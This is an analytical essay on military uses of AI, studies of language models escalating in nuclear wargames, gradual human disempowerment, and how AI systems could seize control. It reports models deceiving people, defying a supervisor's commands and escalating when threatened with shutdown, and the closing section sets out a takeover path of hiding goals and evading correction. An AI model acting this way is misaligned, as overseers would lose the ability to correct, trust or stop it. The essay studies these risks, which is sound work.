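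The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far the US military already depends on such systems. Anthropic had a two-year contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was running on classified networks across the government. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays reports that the military used Claude in January's raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, although Anthropic's rules forbade using it to facilitate violence. Anthropic said it could not comment on specific operations. The company then refused to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump declared that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, but within hours US forces used them in an attack on Iran.

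Hegseth said the government would phase Claude out over six months, and the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI hours after it dropped Anthropic. The government could refuse one supplier, but it needed months to stop using that supplier's model. It did not try to return to planning without AI, and fewer officers will remember how to do that as they hand more work to software.

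## What AI models do when they command in simulated crises

Maven proposes targets, but as far as anyone outside government knows, no state lets an AI model decide whether to start a war or when to end it. Researchers have therefore put models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they do.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in command during simulated crises. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model determined the results. All five escalated conflicts, often unpredictably, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were nonetheless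 more common. They also summarise a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. These models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

When a model also works out the consequences, models' words determine both what a leader attempts and what happens as a result, as Matlin (2026) points out in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*. If the model describing the world tends to make every quarrel worse, the models playing leaders may look more aggressive than they are.

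### Payne's crisis game

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used fixed rules instead. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented states resemble Cold War rivals, one with more warheads and better technology and the other with a much larger army. The crises include a dispute that nervous allies are watching, a race for rare minerals and a feared first strike.

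Each turn has three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assesses the situation, its own judgment and its rival's honesty. It then forecasts the rival's next move. Finally, it chooses a public signal, which announces what it will do, and a private action, which can be different. Both sides act at the same time. They can look back at each other's signals and actions from the past five turns, and they remember serious betrayals for longer.

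The actions form a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their numbers.

| Value | Number of options | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | 1 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Protests, sanctions and conventional fighting |
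| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear signals, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 to 950 | 2 | Threats of all-out nuclear attack |
| 1000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and other cities |

The side that acts higher on the ladder gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game outright. Nuclear moves carry a 5–15% risk of an accident that pushes the action up by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident learns that the escalation was unintended.

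### How often the models went nuclear

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that 95% of games saw the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, but also that crossing this threshold was less common than making threats. Both statements come from Payne's paper, and they are compatible because the first counts games and the second counts sides. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side took an action rated 450 or higher, the threshold for tactical nuclear use. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. Of the 42 sides across all games, 32 went that far (Claude 12 times out of 14, Gemini 11 and GPT-5.2 nine), while 41 at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons.

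Even these figures may overstate nuclear use. They include accidents and every move at 450 or above, a range that covers two threats of all-out attack, so a side could cross the "tactical use" threshold without firing anything. Nuclear use was also much rarer per move than per game. By one of Payne's counts, the models made 28 moves at 450 or above before the final turn of a game. Even if both sides had also made such a move on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 moves, or about 11%.

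All-out nuclear war happened in three of the 21 games. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated the lower step it had chosen. Accidents occurred in 18 games, and no model ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted them to consider doing so.

No model made a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of moves. Rivals de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, a category that includes mere signals. For moves at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. It is hard to conclude from these figures that nuclear threats fail to deter, because he does not report how often rivals de-escalated after non-nuclear moves.

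### Three styles of play, and what deadlines changed

Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other models. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which built trust. At middle levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. It often threatened all-out attack but never carried one out. Gemini kept to its signals only half the time and described its unpredictable reputation as "a tool, not just a trait". GPT-5.2 usually did what it announced. In games without a deadline, it announced restraint, and it lost all four of those it played against other models.

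Payne calls it deception when a side's action differs from its signal. But according to his detailed account of the procedure, each side sees the other's signal only after both have moved. If so, a false signal could build or ruin the sender's reputation, but could not mislead the rival on the turn it was sent.

Twelve of the games had a deadline. In these, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games against the other models, and the median of its highest action per game was 900, up from 175 in the open-ended games. It crossed the 450 threshold in every game with a deadline, but in only one of six open-ended games. On the last turn of the race for minerals, it was behind, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. In another game, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to stick to conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly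 limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an attack on cities.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was restrained because it was trained on people's ratings of its replies, which gave it a high threshold for escalation but not a prohibition. He cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. A test without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look far safer than it was with one. Real crises usually involve time pressure, which is partly why commanders want AI.

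The games with deadlines also used different stories, including the feared first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. But he reports that even in the first-strike story, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in early rounds, when nothing enforced the deadline. This is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

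### Did the rules reward escalation?

A player who only wants to win Payne's game has good reason to escalate, because taking the higher action gains territory and conceding loses it. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation, such as the line "success requires decisive nuclear action" in the first-strike story.

A small calculation shows how much the scoring matters near a deadline. Suppose a losing player can accept defeat, worth 0, or launch a strike. The strike brings victory, worth 1, with probability *p*, and otherwise brings a catastrophe worth −*C*. The strike has the higher expected value if

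*p* > *C*/(1 + *C*).

If a catastrophe counts as no worse than any other defeat, *C* is 0 and any chance of victory justifies the strike. If it is nine times as bad as victory is good, the strike is justified only if its chance of success is above 90%. Payne's rules are close to the first case, since territory decides who wins and deaths do not count. GPT-5.2's last-minute strikes were therefore good play under those rules. People also fire missiles in strategy games that they would never fire in real life.

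Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) reports that the models had been reminded how devastating nuclear war is and showed little horror at it. The results are good evidence that these models did not reliably hold back when a game rewarded escalation, but weaker evidence about what they would do if nobody asked them to win.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, came closer to testing this. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let each side set its own aims. The players avoided war, even when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The change in Red's instructions therefore mattered more than its new weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could invent moves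 instead of picking from a list, so they don't claim to know why their results differ from Payne's.

### One model, three very different results

Two other studies included GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to choose the final move in a board game. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons. The country's leaders expect it to win, and a strike guarantees victory with no retaliation. In one version, the country is certain to win even without a strike.

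*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crises written by experts and 75 other problems, such as whether to join an arms control agreement. In each crisis, the model recommended one of five responses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The prompts named real countries and set no score to maximise. The researchers asked every variation five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

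| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a whole game | 9 of 14 sides reached 450 or above |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a game it should win | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one response to a crisis | Under 2% of answers recommended nuclear use |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a whole game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, roughly the average length of Payne's. This explains part of the gap with Payne's result, but none of the gap with Touchent's results, which also come from a single decision. It therefore makes little sense to call GPT-5.2 hawkish or dovish without describing the task.

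Calling the task a game may change how models answer. Touchent found that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the same choice was a move in an academic game. Models also seem to treat a real war differently. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models forecasting this year's war with Iran rated nuclear threats as plausible but an actual nuclear detonation as highly unlikely. This is only mildly reassuring, because forecasting what others will do is a different task from commanding.

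The text that models learn from may also matter. League and Dawson quote the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame escalation on training data that contains a lot of coercive strategy and deterrence theory and much less on calming a crisis. Touchent's experiment with languages supports the idea that training text matters. When the strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched it in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. In a further test with an English prompt, the launch rate was 93% when the model was told to reason in English and 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral concerns that were not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. But five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so this kind of training data can't be the whole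 explanation.

### Would people do any better?

Payne's study had no human players, so it cannot show that models escalate more than people would. Human wargames are also an imperfect standard because, as League and Dawson observe, games give people a strong bias towards action that is contrary to reality.

The most direct comparison comes from a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues put models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne says the study found the models "significantly more aggressive". Touchent quotes more cautious wording from the study, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario affected them significantly. The game had no nuclear options, according to Jensen and colleagues, and the models are now several generations old. The study shows that models and experts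 can differ, but not that today's models are more likely than experts to start a nuclear war.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame at George Mason University in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and the game lasted five turns, representing about a day. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic oil, released staged footage of the boarding and began deniable undersea operations. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument.

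The AI never made a nuclear threat and stayed below open conflict. Experts on Russia thought it too calm, since the real Kremlin is more volatile and more willing to take symbolic risks. But the AI's instructions in the George Mason game subtracted points for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and there was a lot of it. With a single George Mason game and no human team playing Russia for comparison, we can't tell how the AI would have behaved without the penalty.

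*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay of the British defence think tank RUSI, offers some support for the view that people escalate too. Keay used AI models to simulate American nuclear strategy in detailed future wars, including one with China over Taiwan in 2030. The models tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a campaign, not when their country faced collapse, and the strikes usually stayed limited. Keay says that exercises with human players had similar results. However, he had given the models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, so the agreement might reflect what human strategists already believed.

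### From commander to adviser

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He argues that the studies still matter because models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, and will do so more as they improve. US forces' use of Claude shows that models already have this role, at least in conventional war.

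In the crises that Jensen and colleagues wrote, each of the eight models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of its answers. Such advice can matter even if it never recommends a nuclear strike. The researchers worry that advisers who suggest threats so readily could make them seem normal. The study has no human answers for comparison, so we don't know whether expert advisers would suggest nuclear threats less often.

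The advice was also inconsistent. Only 43% of the crisis prompts got the same answer in all five runs. For 24%, a model's advice was a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Two officers who asked the same system the same question could get very different advice, and neither would know unless they compared answers.

A model's explanation may not help people judge its advice. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), published in November, describes informal tests of newer models. In one test, a country can save 1,000 of its civilians by destroying a missile battery, but the strike will kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when it played China against the United States, though the wording was otherwise identical. Its explanations appealed to proportionality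 and the laws of war, and never gave the enemy's identity as a reason. Anyone who read only one of them would have found a respectable argument and no sign that swapping the countries would reverse it. The pattern was weaker in one related model and absent in another, and these are one writer's experiments, not a controlled study.

In another of Fitoussi's tests, an AI manages a minor naval incident. xAI's Grok always de-escalated at first. When Fitoussi added that parliament would shut the AI down if it de-escalated again, Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs. The other four models still almost always de-escalated. An adviser like Grok could therefore seem safe until someone threatened to shut it down.

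Keay is more hopeful about AI advisers. He thinks their main effect will be on how people think about escalation, because models can explore far more ways a crisis might unfold than a human staff could. Leaders would use them to map possibilities rather than predict the outcome, and would still make the decisions themselves. Because the models' answers vary, this use suits them better than asking for a single recommendation. A staff that runs the same crisis hundreds of times will see how much the answers differ. It can also swap the countries, remove the deadline or change the stated goal to find out which of these the advice depends on. All of that takes time, and a leader with six minutes to decide may get only one answer.

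## How small losses of influence reinforce one another

A leader who follows bad advice from a machine can lose the next election. A worker who loses a job to a machine can vote for a party that promises to tax its owner. People who lose influence in one place can often use their influence somewhere else to win it back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this stops working if AI weakens people in many places at once, because each loss makes the others harder to reverse. They make six claims:

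1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. The less they need people, the weaker both kinds of influence become.
4. Where they already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
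5. Trouble in one of them spreads to the others, as when a rich industry buys favourable laws.
6. If they all drift in this way, people end up disempowered, and perhaps unable to survive.

Plenty of historical evidence supports claims 1 and 5, while claim 6 is a prediction. Claim 2 is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, no society has ever been able to do without human work.

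### Being heard and being needed

Kulveit and colleagues call people's deliberate influence "explicit" alignment, such as voting, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. "Implicit" alignment is a by-product of institutions' need for people. Employers, for example, support the schools that teach their future staff. If machines did all the work, employers would lose that reason to support schools, and parents would have to secure school funding through their votes alone.

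Obedient AI does not solve this problem. Suppose an insurer tells its AI to cut costs, a news site tells its AI to hold readers' attention, and a ministry tells its AI to collect more tax. Every system does as it is told, but nobody has told any of them to preserve people's influence. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argued in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that competition would still create a race to the bottom even if your personal AI were perfectly aligned with you. Critics have concentrated on the argument's assumption that people will keep giving such narrow instructions even when they can see the consequences.

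### From profits to policy and back

Suppose a software company sells AI that settles insurance claims. State law requires a person to review every refusal, so insurers still employ reviewers. The company spends some of its profits helping elect politicians who favour a looser national law that would override the state's. The law passes, and the insurers dismiss their reviewers and spend part of the savings on more software. The company then has more profit to spend on the next law, while the reviewers' union has lost members and has less to spend on opposing it. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to disempower people, as long as they want to sell software.

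Whether such a loop runs out of control depends on its strength. If every extra $100 of profit leads, through politics, to another $50 in the next round, the gains shrink each time and never add up to more than $200. If it leads to $120, the gains grow, and the tenth round after the first brings in about $620. Sienicki and Sienicki note that reinforcing effects may remain bounded, so anyone relying on a feedback has to establish its direction and strength. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate the strength of theirs. One of their examples, the tobacco industry, spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes, but that loop did not run forever. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in public places.

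The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a partial test of whether AI money can buy political influence. Much of the money went through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, much like the software company in the example. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. AI money therefore funded competing policy goals, which the simple loop does not allow for.

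Neither side got much for its money. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He suggests that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

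Money can also influence politicians without deciding who wins. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry's main network rewards loyalty by giving fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. All 74 of these candidates won, compared with 10 of the 18 it backed in competitive races. White adds that much of these groups' power over Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A lawmaker who watched a network spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to write an AI law, and that decision would not show up in any election result. The midterms are therefore good evidence that AI money cannot reliably pick winners, but weaker evidence that it has no effect on policy.

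If the loop takes hold, people could use one institution to repair the damage done by another, for example by asking the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, because people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Letting the government regulate AI-made media would give it power over what citizens see and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would make it more vulnerable to whatever influences voters' opinions. None of this proves that the remedies would fail. Depending on an elected government may be much safer than depending on a company, but how safe it is depends on how secure the elections are.

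### Ideas that no longer need people

Machines might influence what voters want as well as what laws they get. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture (beliefs, practices, values, art and media) as a kind of evolution in which ideas compete to spread. Until now, every idea has needed people to hold it, which has limited the harm it could do, because an idea that ruins those people tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American religious sect that forbids its members to have children, numbered in the thousands in the nineteenth century and have only a handful of members today.

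An ideology that harms people is limited by its need for people to spread it, but that limit would weaken if AI systems could write, select and pass on ideas themselves. Such an ideology could survive because machines kept repeating it, and ideas that are easy for machines to copy would have an advantage whether or not they helped people. Machines could also test many versions of a message and keep the most persuasive. People took years to learn to distrust spam and online propaganda, and they might not have that long to learn to distrust these messages.

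Kulveit and colleagues offer "Sydney" as an early example of culture without human hosts. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training material for later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small, and the example is only partial, since Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress it.

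People could lose influence over culture as a whole even if human culture did not decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and reach more people than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. Similarly, people might make more music and films than ever while machines produced most of what shaped public opinion. This would strengthen the loop between profits and policy, because voters who had absorbed the idea that human reviewers are slow and prejudiced would not object when the insurers dismissed those reviewers.

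Cheap AI would also help people who want to defend human influence. If anyone can make a brilliant film for a few dollars, they can too, and audiences may prefer theirs. But audiences choose according to tastes that culture has already formed, and they often choose things that are bad for them. This defence works best if people can easily find films from both sides, and much less well if a few companies' systems decide which film each person sees. Kulveit and colleagues note that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

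### Drift or collapse

In this account, institutions keep running smoothly after people have lost control of them. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different process, in which institutions break down. Under this "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

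Her main illustration is a story set in 2040 about several troubles, any one of which society might have survived alone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, and citizens no longer trust them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because nobody knows what to believe, governments cannot restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

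Kasirzadeh agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that no single machine needs to seize power, but they disagree about the cause, the ending and the remedy. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI working so well that people become unnecessary, perhaps while the economy is booming. In Kasirzadeh's account, misuse, errors and side effects build up until the economy is in ruins. She recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks that could bring down the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues want to monitor people's influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also want limits on AI's influence and stronger democratic institutions.

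A measure that reduces one danger could increase another. A power grid that AI could repair without human engineers would recover faster from the cyberattack Kasirzadeh describes. But engineers would also lose their ability to stop the grid, which is the kind of lost influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but not that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. She describes how the harms could combine but does not estimate how likely this is, and calls for simulations to test the idea.

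### Would honest advisers warn people?

People might avoid both outcomes if, like the energy minister, they could ask an honest AI adviser who would lose from a plan. A company board that learned that a new management system would leave it powerless would reject the system to keep its power, even if it did not care about humanity. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the report on AI-enabled coups, is among those who doubt that people would lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

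Good advice may not be enough when people's interests conflict. Suppose 1,000 firms are each deciding whether to hand their management to AI. A firm that does so gains $5 million but weakens the institutions they all rely on, which costs every firm $10,000. An honest adviser would tell each firm to go ahead, since $5 million is far more than $10,000. If they all follow this advice, each gains $5 million but loses $10 million. An adviser with any foresight would tell the firms that they would be better off agreeing on a rule, and could help them draft it. But the rule would need an enforcer, which advisers can't supply.

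A related worry is that firms that stop to ask for advice will lose to firms that let AI act at once. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that institutions will come to see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and "rationally optimize it away". This worry seems overstated if the AI is aligned with its owners. They could let it make every daily decision at full speed and keep only the decisions about what the profits are for and whether to replace the system. Keeping those powers would cost the firm very little. Doing so becomes expensive if owners cannot be sure that the AI is aligned, because they then have to pay for checks that a reckless rival will skip.

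It also matters whom the adviser serves. Defenders of the gradual argument expect most powerful AI systems to work for institutions rather than individuals. A government's system might refuse to tell a citizen how to force the government to change. Even a private adviser could be a risk if its user came to depend on it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) challenges the old idea that an AI is safe so long as it only answers questions. It treats a person's reliance on the system as something that can change over time, so the person may lose control even though the system never acts for itself. The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose include AI "delegates" that would represent people faithfully, but researchers still have to develop them.

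The argument about advisers applies best to people who already have power. A shareholder with a controlling stake can act on an adviser's warning, but someone with no job and no shares may understand the warning and still be unable to act on it. So if the critics are right, some people will stay in control, but most may not. Humanity would then avoid the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear but end up with the concentration of power that Davidson considers more likely.

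Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI might make better decisions and even increase people's effective control. That is possible, just as a good lawyer can give a client more control over a dispute. But the client can dismiss the lawyer, and a handover increases effective control only if people can still take the decisions back.

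### Why voters might resist

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks that both gradual accounts overlook how people fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that reduces it. The societies they describe slide towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". Real societies have rarely been so passive. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI.

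Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by people expecting very powerful AI. This change might come before the AI itself. If enough people believe that machines are about to take over, they may elect governments that prevent it. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, which has stronger protection for workers, might cope better than the United States. If humans lost control in only some countries, the loss would not be global or clearly permanent.

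His criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, but in her account governments respond with more surveillance, so resistance adds to the danger. Her diagram of the process also allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but expect AI to help governments predict and suppress them. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether resistance will work.

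Suppose again that, in the loop between profits and policy, $100 of extra profit leads to $120 in the next round, but public anger now costs the company $40 of that through new taxes and rules. The next round brings only $80, and the gains keep shrinking in the same proportion, so their total never exceeds $500. Resistance has limited the gains without stopping AI. But if AI later helps the company to calm or ignore the public, so that anger costs it only $10, each $100 leads to $110 and the gains start growing again. Kulveit and colleagues have good reason to worry about this, because strikes, votes and protests all become less effective as institutions need people less.

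Events in the United States in 2026 are strong evidence for Jedlička's claim that AI's advance provokes opposition. In October the polling centre AP-NORC reported, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. In November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. This opposition came well before AI had replaced most workers.

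It is weaker evidence that the opposition can change AI's course. People who vote against a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills, and the company can often build it elsewhere. The election results are also hard to interpret. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, including those backed by the network that wants stronger safeguards, so the losses may have had more to do with a bad year for Republicans than with anger about AI. Progress did not noticeably slow either, and AI's best score on freelance projects more than doubled between July and November.

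Jedlička accepts that present-day protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. He adds that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it opposes, and that people might lose influence gradually for a long time before unrest interrupts the process. His argument gives good reason to doubt that people will lose power without resisting, but much less reason to think they will succeed.

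Even a public that gets its way in one country may face pressure from other countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. How serious this problem is depends on how much growth a country gives up. If it gives up one percentage point a year, its economy will be about 18% smaller after 20 years than it would have been, which a rich democracy could probably tolerate. If it gives up ten points a year, its economy will be 86% smaller, and it would struggle to defend itself against a hostile neighbour that had not limited its use of AI.

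As AI becomes more capable, restraint will probably mean giving up more, and companies will have more reason to evade the rules. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries agree on them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts their argument and writes that "all known options seem horrible". Davidson raises the more hopeful possibility that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. That would work for losses that people can notice and undo, such as a bad law on insurance claims, but not if the institutions needed for a response had stopped depending on people by the time most of them noticed.

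## How AI systems could seize control

People who lose influence gradually have years in which to notice and object. They would have much less time if AI systems took power against their wishes. A seizure of this kind would take five steps:

1. AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
2. Those goals make power useful.
3. The systems hide what they are doing, or work together, for long enough to avoid correction.
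4. They gain the means to resist anyone who tries to stop them.
5. They defeat everyone who still opposes them.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that each step in a chain like this needs its own argument, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others.

### From a wrong goal to a takeover

Engineers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may learn to pursue something that merely tended to accompany high scores. Suppose a ministry trains its planning software to minimise reported blackouts. The software might learn to keep homes supplied or to make blackouts hard to report. A wrong goal could lead to a takeover only if it survived testing and the software pursued it across many tasks and over years.

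In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training will produce such goals by default. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but led to people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. The comparison shows that training can miss its target. But engineers can try to inspect a model and correct it, which has no equivalent in evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers understand far too little about how models work internally to succeed.

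Almost any large goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and less interference. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because the same means are useful for very different goals. It applies even to a machine that doesn't enjoy power or hate people. Sienicki and Sienicki note, however, that not every capable AI must seek power. The argument applies only to systems whose goals extend far beyond the task at hand. Software whose goal is to finish one energy plan by Friday gains nothing from controlling the army, but software whose goal is to keep reported blackouts low forever has a reason to stop a minister from replacing it.

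A system that revealed a goal of seizing control too early would lose its chance, because its developers would retrain it or switch it off. It would have to recognise when people were testing it and behave well until they could no longer stop it. If the plan needed many copies of the system, none could expose the others. The system would also need resources that people couldn't easily take away, such as weapons, human helpers or computers outside its owner's control. To succeed, it would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, including armies and other AI systems.

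### Carlsmith's sum

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise in a similar chain of premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and military strategy, and that can make plans and understand what power would let them do.

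| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
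| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his six premises yields about 5%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain, and keeps his other numbers, also gets about 10%.

Small disagreements about the probability of each premise become large disagreements about the overall probability, because the probabilities are multiplied. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while six at 50% give less than 2%. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's paper, the philosopher David Thorstad arrived at less than one in a million and Soares at more than three in four. The calculation let readers see which premises the reviewers disagreed about, though it did not bring their estimates closer together.

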